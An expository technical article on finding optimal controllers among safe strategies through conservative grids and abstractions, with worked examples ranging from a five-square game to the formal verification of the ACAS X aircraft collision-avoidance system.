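# Conservative discretisation and abstraction for optimising over safe strategies

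## Safe strategies and why they cannot be listed

Conservative discretisation and abstraction are ways of finding a good controller for a system that must never enter certain states. A traffic signal, a warehouse robot and the control unit of a power converter all have to choose actions one after another, perform well by some measure, and avoid forbidden states whatever happens around them. A strategy is a rule for choosing these actions, and it is safe if it always avoids the forbidden states. There are usually infinitely many safe strategies, and for most realistic systems no computer can produce an exact description of the set. Engineers therefore replace the set with a finite or simpler one and look for the best strategy in it. Discretisation replaces continuous quantities, such as position or time, with finitely many values or cells. Abstraction replaces the system with a simpler model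 in which each state stands for many states of the original. Either method is conservative if it never accepts an unsafe strategy, though it may reject some safe ones.

The subject draws on control theory, formal verification (proving properties of programs and machines) and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error.

### The problem

At each moment the system is in some *state*, and the controller picks an *action*. The next state depends on both and on a *disturbance*, which is anything the controller does not choose, such as wind, friction or other traffic. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, write δ(s, a) for the set of all states that may follow action a in state s. A *strategy* is a rule that picks an action based on what the controller has observed so far; many authors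 call it a policy, a controller or a scheduler. A strategy is memoryless if it depends only on the present state, and deterministic if it never chooses at random. A *run* is one possible infinite sequence of states and actions.

A *safety property* φ is the set of states in which the system must always remain. A strategy is *safe* if every run that can occur under it stays in φ for ever. This is a severe demand, since a single possible run that leaves φ makes the strategy unsafe, however improbable the run. Each step also has a cost, and once the disturbances have probabilities, each strategy σ has an expected cost. The problem is then:

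minimise the expected cost of σ, over all strategies σ that are safe with respect to φ.

Safety depends only on what can happen. Cost depends on how often it happens.

Replacing the safety constraint with a large penalty for failure does not guarantee a safe strategy. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach on a simulated bouncing ball. Every tenth of a second the controller may hit the ball, but a hit takes effect only if the ball is at least four metres high. Each hit carries a penalty of 1, and letting the ball come to rest carries a penalty of 1,000. A learning algorithm found a near-optimal strategy that averaged about 48 hits in 120 seconds, but it was not safe. This can happen because the expected penalty weights each failure by its probability, so a strategy that rarely fails can have a lower expected penalty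 than a safe strategy that needs more hits. Raising the penalty for failure makes such failures rarer but does not rule them out.

### A game on five squares

A small game illustrates the set of safe strategies. Five squares in a row are numbered 0 to 4, and square 4 is a pit, so φ = {0, 1, 2, 3}. The controller can move a piece left or right, or let it stay. There is a wall to the left of square 0, so moving left from there has no effect. After any move, wind may push the piece one square to the right.

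| Square | Left leads to | Stay leads to | Right leads to | Moves that keep the piece safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | left, stay, right |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | left, stay, right |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | left, stay |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 | left |

From each of the squares 0 to 3, at least one move is certain to end in a square from 0 to 3, so a strategy that always chooses such a move never leaves these squares. The *controllable set*, the states from which some safe strategy exists, is therefore {0, 1, 2, 3}. A deterministic memoryless strategy fixes one move per square. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 of these, and 1 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 of them are safe from every starting square, which is still few enough to list.

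With memory, however, there can be infinitely many safe strategies. For example, a controller that counts its visits to square 2 can stay on the first k visits and go left on all later ones. Each k = 0, 1, 2, … gives a different strategy, and all of them are safe. A time limit would make the number finite but still very large. Over ten moves, there are 18^10 (about 3.6 trillion) safe strategies even among the deterministic ones that depend only on the square and the move number. With no time limit, no list, even an infinite one, can contain every safe strategy. This is because every infinite sequence of lefts and stays gives a safe strategy that follows the sequence on successive visits to square 2, and Cantor's diagonal argument shows that such sequences cannot all be listed.

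Randomisation gives infinitely many safe strategies, even without memory. In square 2 the controller may go left with probability p and stay with probability 1 − p, and every p between 0 and 1 is safe. Across all four squares, the memoryless randomised safe strategies form a five-dimensional solid whose corners are the 18 deterministic strategies. The five dimensions are one free probability in square 2 and two each in squares 0 and 1.

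### One finite table for infinitely many strategies

The last column of the table nevertheless captures every one of these strategies. To see why, it helps to have the general procedure by which one computes such a column. Start with W₀ = φ. In each round, keep a state only if some action is certain to lead back into the current set:

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : for some action a, every state in δ(s, a) lies in Wₖ }.

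The procedure stops when a round removes nothing, which must happen because there are finitely many states and each earlier round removes at least one. The result W is the largest set that the rule leaves unchanged, called its greatest fixpoint, and it is exactly the controllable set. In each state s of W, the *maximally permissive strategy* M allows every action a for which δ(s, a) lies wholly inside W.

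In the game above, the first round removes nothing, so the procedure stops at once. Either of two small changes makes it remove squares. First, suppose that the left move fails in square 3. Staying there risks the pit, so the first round removes square 3. Square 2 survives but loses its stay move, because a gust could carry the piece to square 3, where no move guarantees safety. Square 1 loses its right move for the same reason. Only 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 deterministic memoryless strategies remain. Now suppose instead that the left move still works in square 3, but a gust can push the piece by up to two squares. The first round removes square 3, the second removes square 2, and the third removes squares 1 and 0. No safe strategy exists, because even if the piece always moves left, gusts can carry it at least one square closer to the pit on each move.

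Suppose the controller observes the full state and safety must hold with certainty. Then a strategy that starts in W is safe exactly when M allows every action the strategy may take after every history that can occur under it. Optimisation relies on this equivalence.

For one direction, suppose a run starts in W and the strategy chooses only allowed actions. Each allowed action leads only to states in W, whatever the disturbance, so the run never leaves W. Since W lies inside φ, the strategy is safe, whether or not it uses memory or chance to choose among the allowed actions.

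For the other direction, suppose that after some possible history the strategy gives positive probability to an action that M does not allow. Some disturbance then takes the system to a state outside W. If this state is outside φ, the run is unsafe. Otherwise, the procedure removed the state in some round k, because each of its actions had a possible successor that was unsafe or had been removed in an earlier round. Any action the strategy takes next can lead to such a successor, where the same reasoning applies with a smaller k. The run can therefore leave φ within k steps, so the strategy is not safe.

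Nine allowed moves thus represent uncountably many strategies, and a controller restricted to them can still use the best safe strategy. Removing the forbidden moves leaves an ordinary *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model in which each action leads to next states with given probabilities, and standard methods find the strategy with the lowest average penalty. Suppose that a gust blows half the time and that each step incurs a penalty of one unit for every square between the piece and square 3. The best safe strategy goes right in squares 0 and 1, stays in square 2 and goes left in square 3. From squares 1, 2 and 3, these moves put the piece in square 2 or square 3 with equal probability, for an average penalty of half a unit per step, and no allowed move does better. With other penalties the best strategy may differ, but the table stays the same. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning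 with temporal logic constraints* (2015) relies on this separation. It first extracts a permissive strategy, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best strategy inside it for a reward function unknown beforehand.

### Where the idea comes from

The construction is older than its use in machine learning. In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control, a theory of systems that change state through abrupt events, such as the arrival of a part in a factory or the breakdown of a machine. A supervisor can disable some events but not others, such as breakdowns. These uncontrollable events correspond to the gusts. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set of legal event sequences. A set of sequences is controllable if an uncontrollable event can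 never take the system out of it. *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* then characterised this largest set as a greatest fixpoint, which can be computed in finitely many steps when finite automata describe the sequences.

A largest controllable set exists because the union of two controllable sets is again controllable, so one can merge all of them, as Ramadge and Wonham explain in their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. They call the result the "minimally restrictive" solution. If the system has m states and the specification n, the computation converges after at most mn rounds. In their worked example, a cat and a mouse are in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, and the supervisor can close all but one of the doors. The animals must never share a room and must always be able to return to where they started. The least restrictive supervisor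 needs only two states of its own. While both animals are at home, either may leave. Once one has left, the doors confine the other to its room.

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, applied the idea to games on graphs, where one player stands for the controller and the other for its environment. They compared strategies by the behaviours that each allows, and proved that the controller in a safety game has a largest winning strategy, which needs no memory and allows any move that stays in the winning set. Conversely, they proved that any game with a largest winning strategy is essentially a safety game. Suppose, for example, that the piece in the row of squares must eventually reach square 0, and that no wind blows. A winning strategy may wait any finite number of steps before setting off. A strategy that allowed everything these strategies allow would also allow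 waiting for ever, and would fail. The table of allowed moves therefore depends on the requirement being one that a run can violate only at a definite moment.

Using a single table of allowed actions also relies on the other conditions of the equivalence. If the requirement only limits the probability of failure, one table no longer suffices in general, because taking a risk in one state reduces the risk allowed in others. If the controller does not see the full state, it has to track the set of states the system might be in. For example, a player who cannot tell square 2 from square 3 cannot safely stay in square 2, even though the table allows it, unless earlier observations rule out square 3. A system with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that dynamic programming easily solves the supervisory control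 problem under perfect observation, but that the problem is in general intractable under imperfect observation.

### Where the exact method stops

Most physical systems, unlike the five-square example, involve continuous quantities. The bouncing ball's height and velocity are both real numbers. A steering angle can take any value in an interval, and a controller may be able to switch a valve at any moment. Even the deterministic memoryless strategies are uncountable in such systems, since each is a function on a continuous space, and most of these functions have no finite description.

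The fixpoint rule is still well defined for such systems, but a computer may never finish applying it. Suppose the state is a number x that doubles at every step, there is only one action, and φ is the interval from −1 to 1. After k rounds, the interval from −1/2ᵏ to 1/2ᵏ remains. Only x = 0 is controllable, and no finite number of rounds shrinks the interval to that point. Stopping early therefore means treating some unsafe states as safe.

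A mathematician can see the limit at a glance in this example, but it has been proved that no method always finds it for systems in general. Such systems are modelled as *hybrid automata*, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second in one valve position and rises at 1 to 3 centimetres per second in the other. The reachability problem asks whether such a system can ever enter a given set of states, such as an overflow. A strategy is safe if the system cannot reach an unsafe state under it. If a system offers only one action, it has only one strategy, and deciding whether that strategy is safe is the reachability problem. An algorithm that computed the safe strategies of every hybrid system would therefore decide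 reachability for all of them.

Henzinger and his co-authors proved that reachability is undecidable even for timed automata with one stopwatch, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every such machine whether it can reach a given state, such as an unsafe one. A timed automaton is a finite machine with clocks that all run at the same constant speed, and a stopwatch is a clock that the machine can pause. The proof encodes programs that operate on two whole-number counters, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. A single real quantity can hold a whole number of any size, for instance by storing n as 1/2ⁿ, so a few continuous variables that can be manipulated exactly can act as a computer with unlimited memory.

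Reachability is decidable for some useful classes of system. In timed automata, the infinitely many clock readings fall into finitely many groups, and the automaton cannot distinguish readings in the same group. A finite model can therefore represent the system without error. Henzinger and colleagues extended the result to *initialised rectangular automata*, in which each variable changes at a rate within fixed bounds, as the water level does. The automaton must never compare variables that have different bounds on their rates, and it must reset a variable whenever those bounds change. Reachability becomes undecidable if either restriction is relaxed. Henzinger and colleagues translate an automaton with n such variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, and the analysis needs memory polynomial in the size of the description.

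A small change to a model can make a decidable problem undecidable. Reachability for timed automata is decidable when the coefficients in the clock conditions are rational, but *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999) proves that it becomes undecidable when they come from the set {1, √2}. No measurement could distinguish a rational coefficient from an irrational one very close to it, so such results have limited physical significance. They rule out an exact algorithm for a whole class of models, but a particular system may still have a proof of safety, and an algorithm may still answer "safe" only when that is correct and give up otherwise. Conservative approximation uses the second possibility.

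Dividing a continuous space into cells does not by itself avoid the difficulty, because playing the finite game on the cells requires knowing which cells can follow which. Brorholt and colleagues, who use cells for the bouncing ball, note that computing this relation exactly for their hybrid systems leads back to the undecidable reachability problem.

### Safety of a distribution

Even a finite system with only three states can be hard to handle if the safety requirement concerns the probabilities of the states. Such requirements are natural for large populations. In a chemical reaction network, for example, the concentration of some complex might be required never to exceed 10 per cent. Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) study MDPs in this way in *MDPs as Distribution Transformers*, following how a strategy changes the distribution over states at each step.

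Their example has states A, B and C. In A, action a keeps the system in A and action b sends it to B. The system always moves from B to C. From C, it returns to A with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays in C. It starts in A with probability 3/4 and in B with probability 1/4, and the probability of being in B must equal 1/4 at every step.

Everything in B leaves at the next step, so exactly a quarter of the total probability must move from A to B each time. At the first step A holds 3/4, so the strategy must choose b with probability 1/3. A, B and C then hold 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so b needs probability 1/2. After that they hold 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and b needs 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. After i steps A holds 1/4 + 1/2ⁱ⁺¹, which approaches a quarter without ever reaching it. The probability of b therefore tends to 1 and that of a to 0, and neither ever repeats a value. The paper gives the limit of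 a's probability as 1, but its own formula tends to 0.

Akshay and colleagues conclude that the safe strategy requires infinite memory and randomisation with arbitrarily small probabilities. This is true if the strategy chooses only by the current state and step number, because it then needs infinitely many different probabilities, which no finite table can hold. A strategy that also uses each run's past needs neither infinite memory nor arbitrarily small probabilities. For example, a run in A can take b with probability 1/3 at the first step, 1/2 at each later step if it has never left A, and 1 if it has returned from C. The probability of being in B is then again exactly 1/4 at every step, and the controller has to distinguish only three situations. Both kinds of strategy must randomise, because all runs in A have the same past at the first step.

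The strategy with endlessly changing probabilities also has a finite description if it may depend on the current distribution: choose b with probability 1/4 divided by the current probability of A. Akshay and his co-authors prove that strategies that depend only on the state and the current distribution always suffice for this kind of safety. But the set of distributions is continuous, so the three-state system becomes a control problem on a continuous space.

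Their hardness result does not depend on how one counts memory. Even for a system with no choices, a known starting distribution and a requirement as simple as "the probability of this state never exceeds r", deciding whether the requirement always holds is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether a particular entry is positive in every power of a given matrix. Whether any algorithm can solve that problem in general is a long-standing open question in number theory. If the starting distribution can be chosen and the safe set is a closed convex polytope, an algorithm can decide whether a safe start exists, but the known method does not produce the strategy that keeps the system safe from there.

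## What makes an approximation conservative

A conservative method may reject safe strategies but never certifies an unsafe one, so the strategies it certifies form an *inner approximation*, a subset of the safe strategies. An *outer approximation* contains every safe strategy and may also contain unsafe ones.

Allowing more behaviour in a model can reduce the number of strategies that a method accepts as safe. Suppose a simplified model includes every run that each strategy has in the real system, and perhaps some that could never occur. If all of a strategy's runs in the model stay in φ, then its real runs do too, so the strategy is safe. The method may still reject a safe strategy, because an impossible run may leave φ in the model. If the model omits a real run, the method may accept an unsafe strategy, since the omitted run may be the one that leaves φ.

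A conservative approximation can add options for the disturbance but not for the controller. If the model includes an action that the real controller lacks, the method may certify a strategy that the real controller cannot carry out.

### Safe on cells, safe on states

Suppose a grid divides the state space into finitely many cells. Brorholt and colleagues draw an arrow C →ₐ C′ whenever action a can take some state in cell C to some state in cell C′. A cell is safe only if it lies entirely inside φ. The fixpoint procedure from the five squares then runs on the safe cells, following arrows instead of moves. Let K be the set of cells that remain. For each cell in K, the table allows the actions whose arrows all lead into K. The controller looks up the cell that contains the current state.

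Any strategy that starts in K and keeps to this table is safe, by induction on the number of steps. The starting state lies in a cell of K, and therefore in φ. Suppose that after n steps the state s lies in a cell C of K, and the strategy picks an action a that the table allows in C. Whatever the disturbance does, the next state s′ lies in some cell C′. Since a took s to s′, there is an arrow C →ₐ C′. The table allows a in C only if every a-arrow from C leads into K, so C′ belongs to K and s′ lies in φ.

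The only property of the arrows that the proof uses is that there is one for every true successor, so it fails if any of these is missing. Extra arrows do not invalidate the proof, although they may remove cells from K and actions from the table. A method often cannot compute the exact set of successors, but it can therefore use any computable set that contains it.

The same reasoning applies to abstractions that are not grids. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) defines a *feedback refinement relation*, which links each real state to an abstract one under two conditions. Every action available in the abstract state must be available in the real state, and the abstract successors must include the counterparts of all real successors. *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017) proves that cells with over-approximated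 successors meet these conditions. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) proves that the relation must hold if every controller designed on the abstraction is to work on the real system without producing new behaviour.

An abstract state with no available actions trivially meets both conditions. A method that certifies nothing is therefore conservative, so soundness alone does not make an approximation useful.

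### One system on two grids

A system with a single number x as its state shows both points. At each step the controller picks a push u, which is −0.5, 0 or 0.5, and a disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1 adds to it:

next x = 1.5x + u + w.

The safe range φ is [−1, 1]. Without a push, x moves 50% further from 0 at every step, so the controller has to push it back before it leaves the range.

We can find the controllable set by hand here. From any x between 0 and 0.8, a push to the left leads to a value between −0.6 and 0.8. By symmetry, a push to the right is safe between −0.8 and 0. From a state slightly above 0.8, say 0.8 + e, a push to the left with the worst disturbance leads to 0.8 + 1.5e, so the excess grows by half at each step until x passes 1. Either of the other actions takes x past 1 in one step. The controllable set is therefore exactly [−0.8, 0.8].

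As with the number that doubled at every step, the exact procedure never reaches this answer. It yields [−0.933, 0.933], then [−0.889, 0.889], and so on. On a grid the procedure must stop, so we only need to check which set it certifies as safe.

The table gives the range of next states for the cells to the right of 0. The cells are half-open, so [0, 0.5) includes 0 but not 0.5. The left half mirrors the right, except for which endpoint each interval includes.

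| Cell | Push left (u = −0.5) | No push (u = 0) | Push right (u = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Width 0.5** | | | |
| [0, 0.5) | [−0.6, 0.35) | [−0.1, 0.85) | [0.4, 1.35) |
| [0.5, 1) | [0.15, 1.1) | [0.65, 1.6) | [1.15, 2.1) |
| **Width 0.25** | | | |
| [0, 0.25) | [−0.6, −0.025) | [−0.1, 0.475) | [0.4, 0.975) |
| [0.25, 0.5) | [−0.225, 0.35) | [0.275, 0.85) | [0.775, 1.35) |
| [0.5, 0.75) | [0.15, 0.725) | [0.65, 1.225) | [1.15, 1.725) |
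| [0.75, 1) | [0.525, 1.1) | [1.025, 1.6) | [1.525, 2.1) |

With cells of width 0.5, the first round removes [0.5, 1), because even a push to the left may lead as far as 1.1. It removes [−1, −0.5) for the same reason, which leaves [−0.5, 0.5). From [0, 0.5), a push to the left may lead to −0.6, not pushing may lead to 0.85, and a push to the right may lead to 1.35. All three ranges extend beyond the remaining cells, so the second round removes [0, 0.5) and its mirror image, [−0.5, 0). No cells remain, so no state can be certified as safe with this grid, although most of the range is controllable.

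With cells of width 0.25, the first round removes only [0.75, 1) and [−1, −0.75). From [0.5, 0.75), a push to the left leads at most to 0.725, which is inside the remaining set. The same push keeps [0.25, 0.5) inside, and [0, 0.25) stays inside without a push. The second round removes nothing, so the grid certifies [−0.75, 0.75), about 94 per cent of the controllable set.

A grid can fail in this way even when the controller has no choices to make. In an example by Brorholt and colleagues, a point in the plane circles a round obstacle, so every state outside the obstacle is safe, but a grid of 16 unit squares certifies no state. The squares that touch the obstacle are unsafe, and every other square contains a state that moves in one step into a square already removed.

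### Checking only some of the points

Testing only one state per cell is not conservative, because the other states in the cell go unchecked. A test on the grid of width 0.5 might use the centre of each cell and allow every disturbance. From 0.75, a push to the left leads to between 0.525 and 0.725, in the same cell. From 0.25, all three actions lead to safe cells. By symmetry, the cells on the left also pass, so the test certifies the whole of [−1, 1).

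This is wrong. From x = 0.9, which lies in the same cell as 0.75, a push to the left gives 1.35 − 0.5 = 0.85, which the disturbance can raise to 0.95. From there the same push gives 1.425 − 0.5 = 0.925, which the disturbance can raise to 1.025, outside the safe range. The test missed an arrow from the cell to the region beyond 1.

The same problem arises in optimisation when a design y must satisfy g(y, w) ≤ 0 for every w in an infinite set W. Checking only finitely many values of w keeps every acceptable design but can let in unacceptable ones, because the largest value of g over the samples cannot exceed its largest value over W. The result is an outer approximation of the set of acceptable designs, which Diehl (2026) calls "too optimistic" in the lecture slides *Robust Optimization*.

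A bound on how fast g can change repairs the method. Let L be a *Lipschitz constant* of g, meaning that g changes by at most L times the distance between any two values of w. Suppose also that every w lies within distance h of some sample. Now require g(y, wᵢ) ≤ −Lh at each sample wᵢ, instead of merely g(y, wᵢ) ≤ 0. For any w, with wᵢ the nearest sample,

g(y, w) ≤ g(y, wᵢ) + L·|w − wᵢ| ≤ −Lh + Lh = 0.

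On an interval with evenly spaced samples that include both ends, h is half the spacing, so a margin of L times the spacing is more than enough.

The same margin corrects the centre test. Every state in a cell of width 0.5 lies within 0.25 of the centre, and the system stretches distances by a factor of 1.5, so the next states can differ from those of the centre by up to 0.375. The centre's next states range from 0.525 to 0.725. Extending this range by 0.375 at each end gives 0.15 to 1.1, which matches the table.

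In that case the margin excludes no safe strategies, because the system stretches all distances equally. Usually it does exclude some. Suppose we want the largest a for which 4at(1 − t) ≤ 1 at every t between 0 and 1. The curve peaks at t = 1/2, so the largest a is 1. Checking only t = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 admits values of a up to 1.125, where the peak exceeds the limit by an eighth. The slope is at most 4a and no t is more than 1/6 from a sample, so the margin is 2a/3. With this margin, the check certifies a only up to about 0.64. With 100 evenly spaced samples, the margin shrinks and the check certifies a up to 0.98.

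A finite check sometimes needs no margin. Diehl shows that if W is a polytope, the set of all weighted averages of finitely many corners, and g is convex in w, then checking the corners is exact. This is because a convex function's value at a weighted average of the corners cannot exceed the same average of its values at the corners. In the one-dimensional system, the next state is linear in x and w, so the two ends of a cell and the two extreme disturbances determine the whole range of next states. The curve 4at(1 − t) is concave for a > 0 and is zero at its corners, t = 0 and t = 1, so checking only the corners would accept every a.

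### Why the two errors are not equal

A false rejection can reduce performance. With cells of width 0.25, the controller has to push left at x = 0.3, although doing nothing would be safe. But the best remaining strategy is still safe, and a finer grid can recover much of the loss. An engineer who can certify nothing on a grid also knows that the grid is too coarse. A false acceptance voids the guarantee without any such warning. Anyone who judged the two results for cells of width 0.5 by how much was certified would prefer the wrong one.

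Optimisation makes false acceptances more dangerous. If only one in a thousand accepted strategies is unsafe, a strategy picked at random from them is very likely to be safe. But an optimiser picks the strategy with the best objective value, and an unsafe strategy often has a good one because it skips precautions that would worsen that value. For example, the centre test allows a push to the right everywhere in [0, 0.5). Suppose the objective is to minimise the average distance between the next state and 1. At x = 0.45, doing nothing leads to a next state between 0.575 and 0.775, while a push to the right leads to one between 1.075 and 1.275. The push gives a smaller average distance, so the optimiser chooses it, and the system leaves the safe range whatever the disturbance.

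Small errors can do similar damage in ordinary linear programming, because the optimum tends to lie on the boundary of the permitted set. In their textbook *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski examine a problem with 1,000 variables from a public test library. A commercial solver's solution meets one constraint with exact equality. If that constraint's coefficients are off by 0.1 per cent, the solution can violate it by up to 450 per cent of its right-hand side. With random errors of that size, the solution violates the constraint in half of cases, and by more than 150 per cent in 18 per cent of cases. Protecting against such errors worsened the objective value by less than 1 per cent in every problem in the library.

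Caution can be wasteful, and the case against it is strong where failures are mild or reversible. A telephone exchange that had to answer every caller at once, whatever the demand, might need an absurd number of lines. Ben-Tal and colleagues grant that probabilistic guarantees make sense in such services, where a failure rate of one in a thousand means that about one customer in a thousand is dissatisfied. They also concede that worst-case decisions can be "too conservative and thus impractical" in applications with reliable statistics, such as communications and weather forecasting. They are more doubtful about probabilistic guarantees for a decision that a person makes only once, such as choosing a pension fund, because there is no long run in which the failures average out.

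If the worst that can happen is a dropped call, a bounded failure rate is the better choice. The bound must then hold for the strategy the optimiser selects, not just for accepted strategies on average, and the method must never underestimate the failure probability. Tolerating some failures changes the definition of a safe strategy, but the approximation must still reject every strategy that violates the new definition, even if it also rejects some that meet it.

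### Safe tractable approximations

A limit on the probability of failure can be very hard to check directly. Suppose a linear inequality contains random errors, and a decision x must satisfy it with probability at least 1 − ε. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that computing the probability of failure is NP-hard even when the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Simulation needs too many samples once ε is around 0.0001 or smaller. The set of acceptable decisions is also usually not convex, which makes it hard to optimise over.

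They therefore replace the requirement with a *safe convex approximation*. This is a system of convex constraints on x, and possibly on additional variables v, such that whenever x and v satisfy the system, x satisfies the original requirement. The system may exclude some decisions that satisfy the requirement. The approximation is *tractable* if a computer can evaluate its constraints efficiently.

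Their basic example rests on an inequality for independent random errors ζ₁, …, ζₙ that have mean zero and never exceed 1 in size. For any fixed numbers z₁, …, zₙ and any Ω ≥ 0,

Prob( z₁ζ₁ + … + zₙζₙ > Ω·√(z₁² + … + zₙ²) ) ≤ exp(−Ω²/2).

Suppose a lorry carries xᵢ units of product i, for 100 products. A unit of product i weighs mᵢ + ζᵢ kilograms, where mᵢ is the listed weight. The planner wants the risk of overloading to be at most one in a million. Setting exp(−Ω²/2) equal to ε gives Ω = √(2 ln(1/ε)), which is about 5.26 here. The planner can therefore use the convex constraint

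m₁x₁ + … + m₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + Ω·√(x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²) ≤ capacity.

With one unit of each product, the square root is 10, so the planner leaves 52.6 kilograms spare. Protection against every possible combination of errors would require 100 spare kilograms. The new constraint is also a worst-case constraint, but over a ball of radius Ω instead of the full box of possible errors.

The allowance has to cover every distribution that fits the assumptions. If each error were +1 or −1 with equal probability, 46 kilograms would be enough, and if the errors were spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 27 kilograms would be enough. With 27 products or fewer, the formula requires more spare capacity than the full worst case does. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If one faulty scale added or subtracted a kilogram for every product, with equal probability, the lorry would be 100 kilograms over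 its expected weight half the time.

### Aircraft that must not meet

Engineers optimised the strategy of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, before researchers compared it with regions proved safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed the system to succeed TCAS, which airliners have long carried, and FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that American and European regulators now permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

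The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process on a grid of states. They gave a near collision a large negative score and each advisory a small one, because needless alerts disturb pilots. They then used dynamic programming to compute a score for every advisory at every grid point. In flight, the system interpolates between grid points and chooses the advisory with the highest score. This construction is not conservative, because it penalises near collisions without excluding them and its discretised model only approximates the aircraft's motion.

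In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out independently where each advisory is safe. For an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, their model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, then keeps to it or climbs faster. The slowest compliant response traces a parabola followed by a straight line. Every other permitted path lies on or above this one, so if the intruder always stays below or to the side of the protected zone around the slowest path, none of the infinitely many permitted paths leads to a near collision. The researchers proved this with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

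They expressed each safe region as two formulas and proved them equivalent. The first refers to every future moment and suits the proof. The second is a list of inequalities in the present positions and speeds, so checking a state takes only arithmetic. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) later used both formulas to show how a safety proof can carry over from one form of a model to another.

The team then checked the advice of run 13, a development version, at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory fell outside its safe region while some other advisory was inside. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, there are about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of the points. The other 97.7 per cent include points where no advisory passes the test, so not all of them are safe.

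A longer paper by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, counts these hopeless points separately. Under various assumptions about the pilot, it finds between 10.4 and 13.5 billion of them, alongside roughly 15 billion counterexamples. It limits this comparison to the roughly 196 billion points where no earlier advisory is in force, and the counterexamples make up nearly 8 per cent of those points.

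Most of these counterexamples are not design faults. ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later, but this test checks whether an advisory would be safe if the pilot followed it for ever. The researchers therefore proved larger regions, in which a later advisory can still prevent a near collision. When they tested against these regions, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 and 899 million, at most 0.14 per cent of grid points. Some of these are probably false alarms too, because the proofs show that the conditions are sufficient for safety, not that they are necessary. For example, the test fixes the later advisory at the outset, while the real system can choose it as the encounter develops.

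Other counterexamples exposed real faults in ACAS X. In one, the aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 600 feet above it and 4,000 feet ahead is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the horizontal gap is closing at 200 feet per second. Without intervention, the two would pass 20 seconds later, about 560 feet apart vertically. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb, so the aircraft levels off after gaining about 70 feet, and the intruder passes roughly 30 feet above it. The designers had found the same behaviour in simulations and began correcting it in a later version.

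The safe regions are conservative, but the comparison has the same weakness as the centre test because it examines only the grid points. The system interpolates between these points, and an advisory that is not best at any corner of a cell can be best in the middle. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe their comparison as a thorough test and not a verification. The proofs also assume that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later proved safe regions for intruders that manoeuvre within stated limits, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*.

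The 2015 paper proposes ways to use the proofs in the system. The designers could give a prohibitive score to any advisory outside its safe region, either during the optimisation or in flight. Alternatively, a separate component could check the chosen advisory and replace it with a safe one if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues note that this last option has strong theoretical guarantees as long as the model's assumptions hold, but requires an additional decision-making component in the aircraft. Because the check would apply to the actual state in flight, it would also cover the states between the grid points.

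## The case for covering every state with a finite model

The ACAS X comparison covered about 650 billion grid points but none of the states between them. Symbolic control includes those in-between states by computing with sets of states. Researchers in the field, including Paulo Tabuada, Antoine Girard, Giordano Pola, Gunther Reissig and Matthias Rungger, divide the state space into cells and build a finite model in which each cell is one state. They accept a strategy only if it is safe from every point of every cell it relies on, under any disturbance within stated limits.

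A computer cannot test every state, but it can divide the space into a few million cells and compute, for each one, a box that contains every state that may follow. The method also needs only limits on how the system can behave, not probabilities. Engineers often know how hard a car can brake, for example, but not how often its driver will brake that hard.

### Building the model

The engineer chooses the cells, a finite list of actions, and a control period τ (the time between decisions). Leaving out actions is harmless, because it removes options only from the controller. For each cell and action, a program computes a set containing every state the system could be in after time τ, and draws an arrow to every cell the set touches. It treats everything outside the grid as one more unsafe cell.

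The arrows define a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent chooses which of that action's arrows to follow. The fixpoint procedure solves this game, and an optimiser then looks for the best strategy that uses only the allowed actions. By the earlier induction over cells, the resulting strategy is safe if no arrow is missing.

A slightly wrong sensor reading can place the state in a neighbouring cell. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, Reissig, Alexander Weber and Rungger therefore allow one state to belong to several cells. The program then draws an arrow to every cell the sensor might report, so the strategy is safe whichever one the controller receives.

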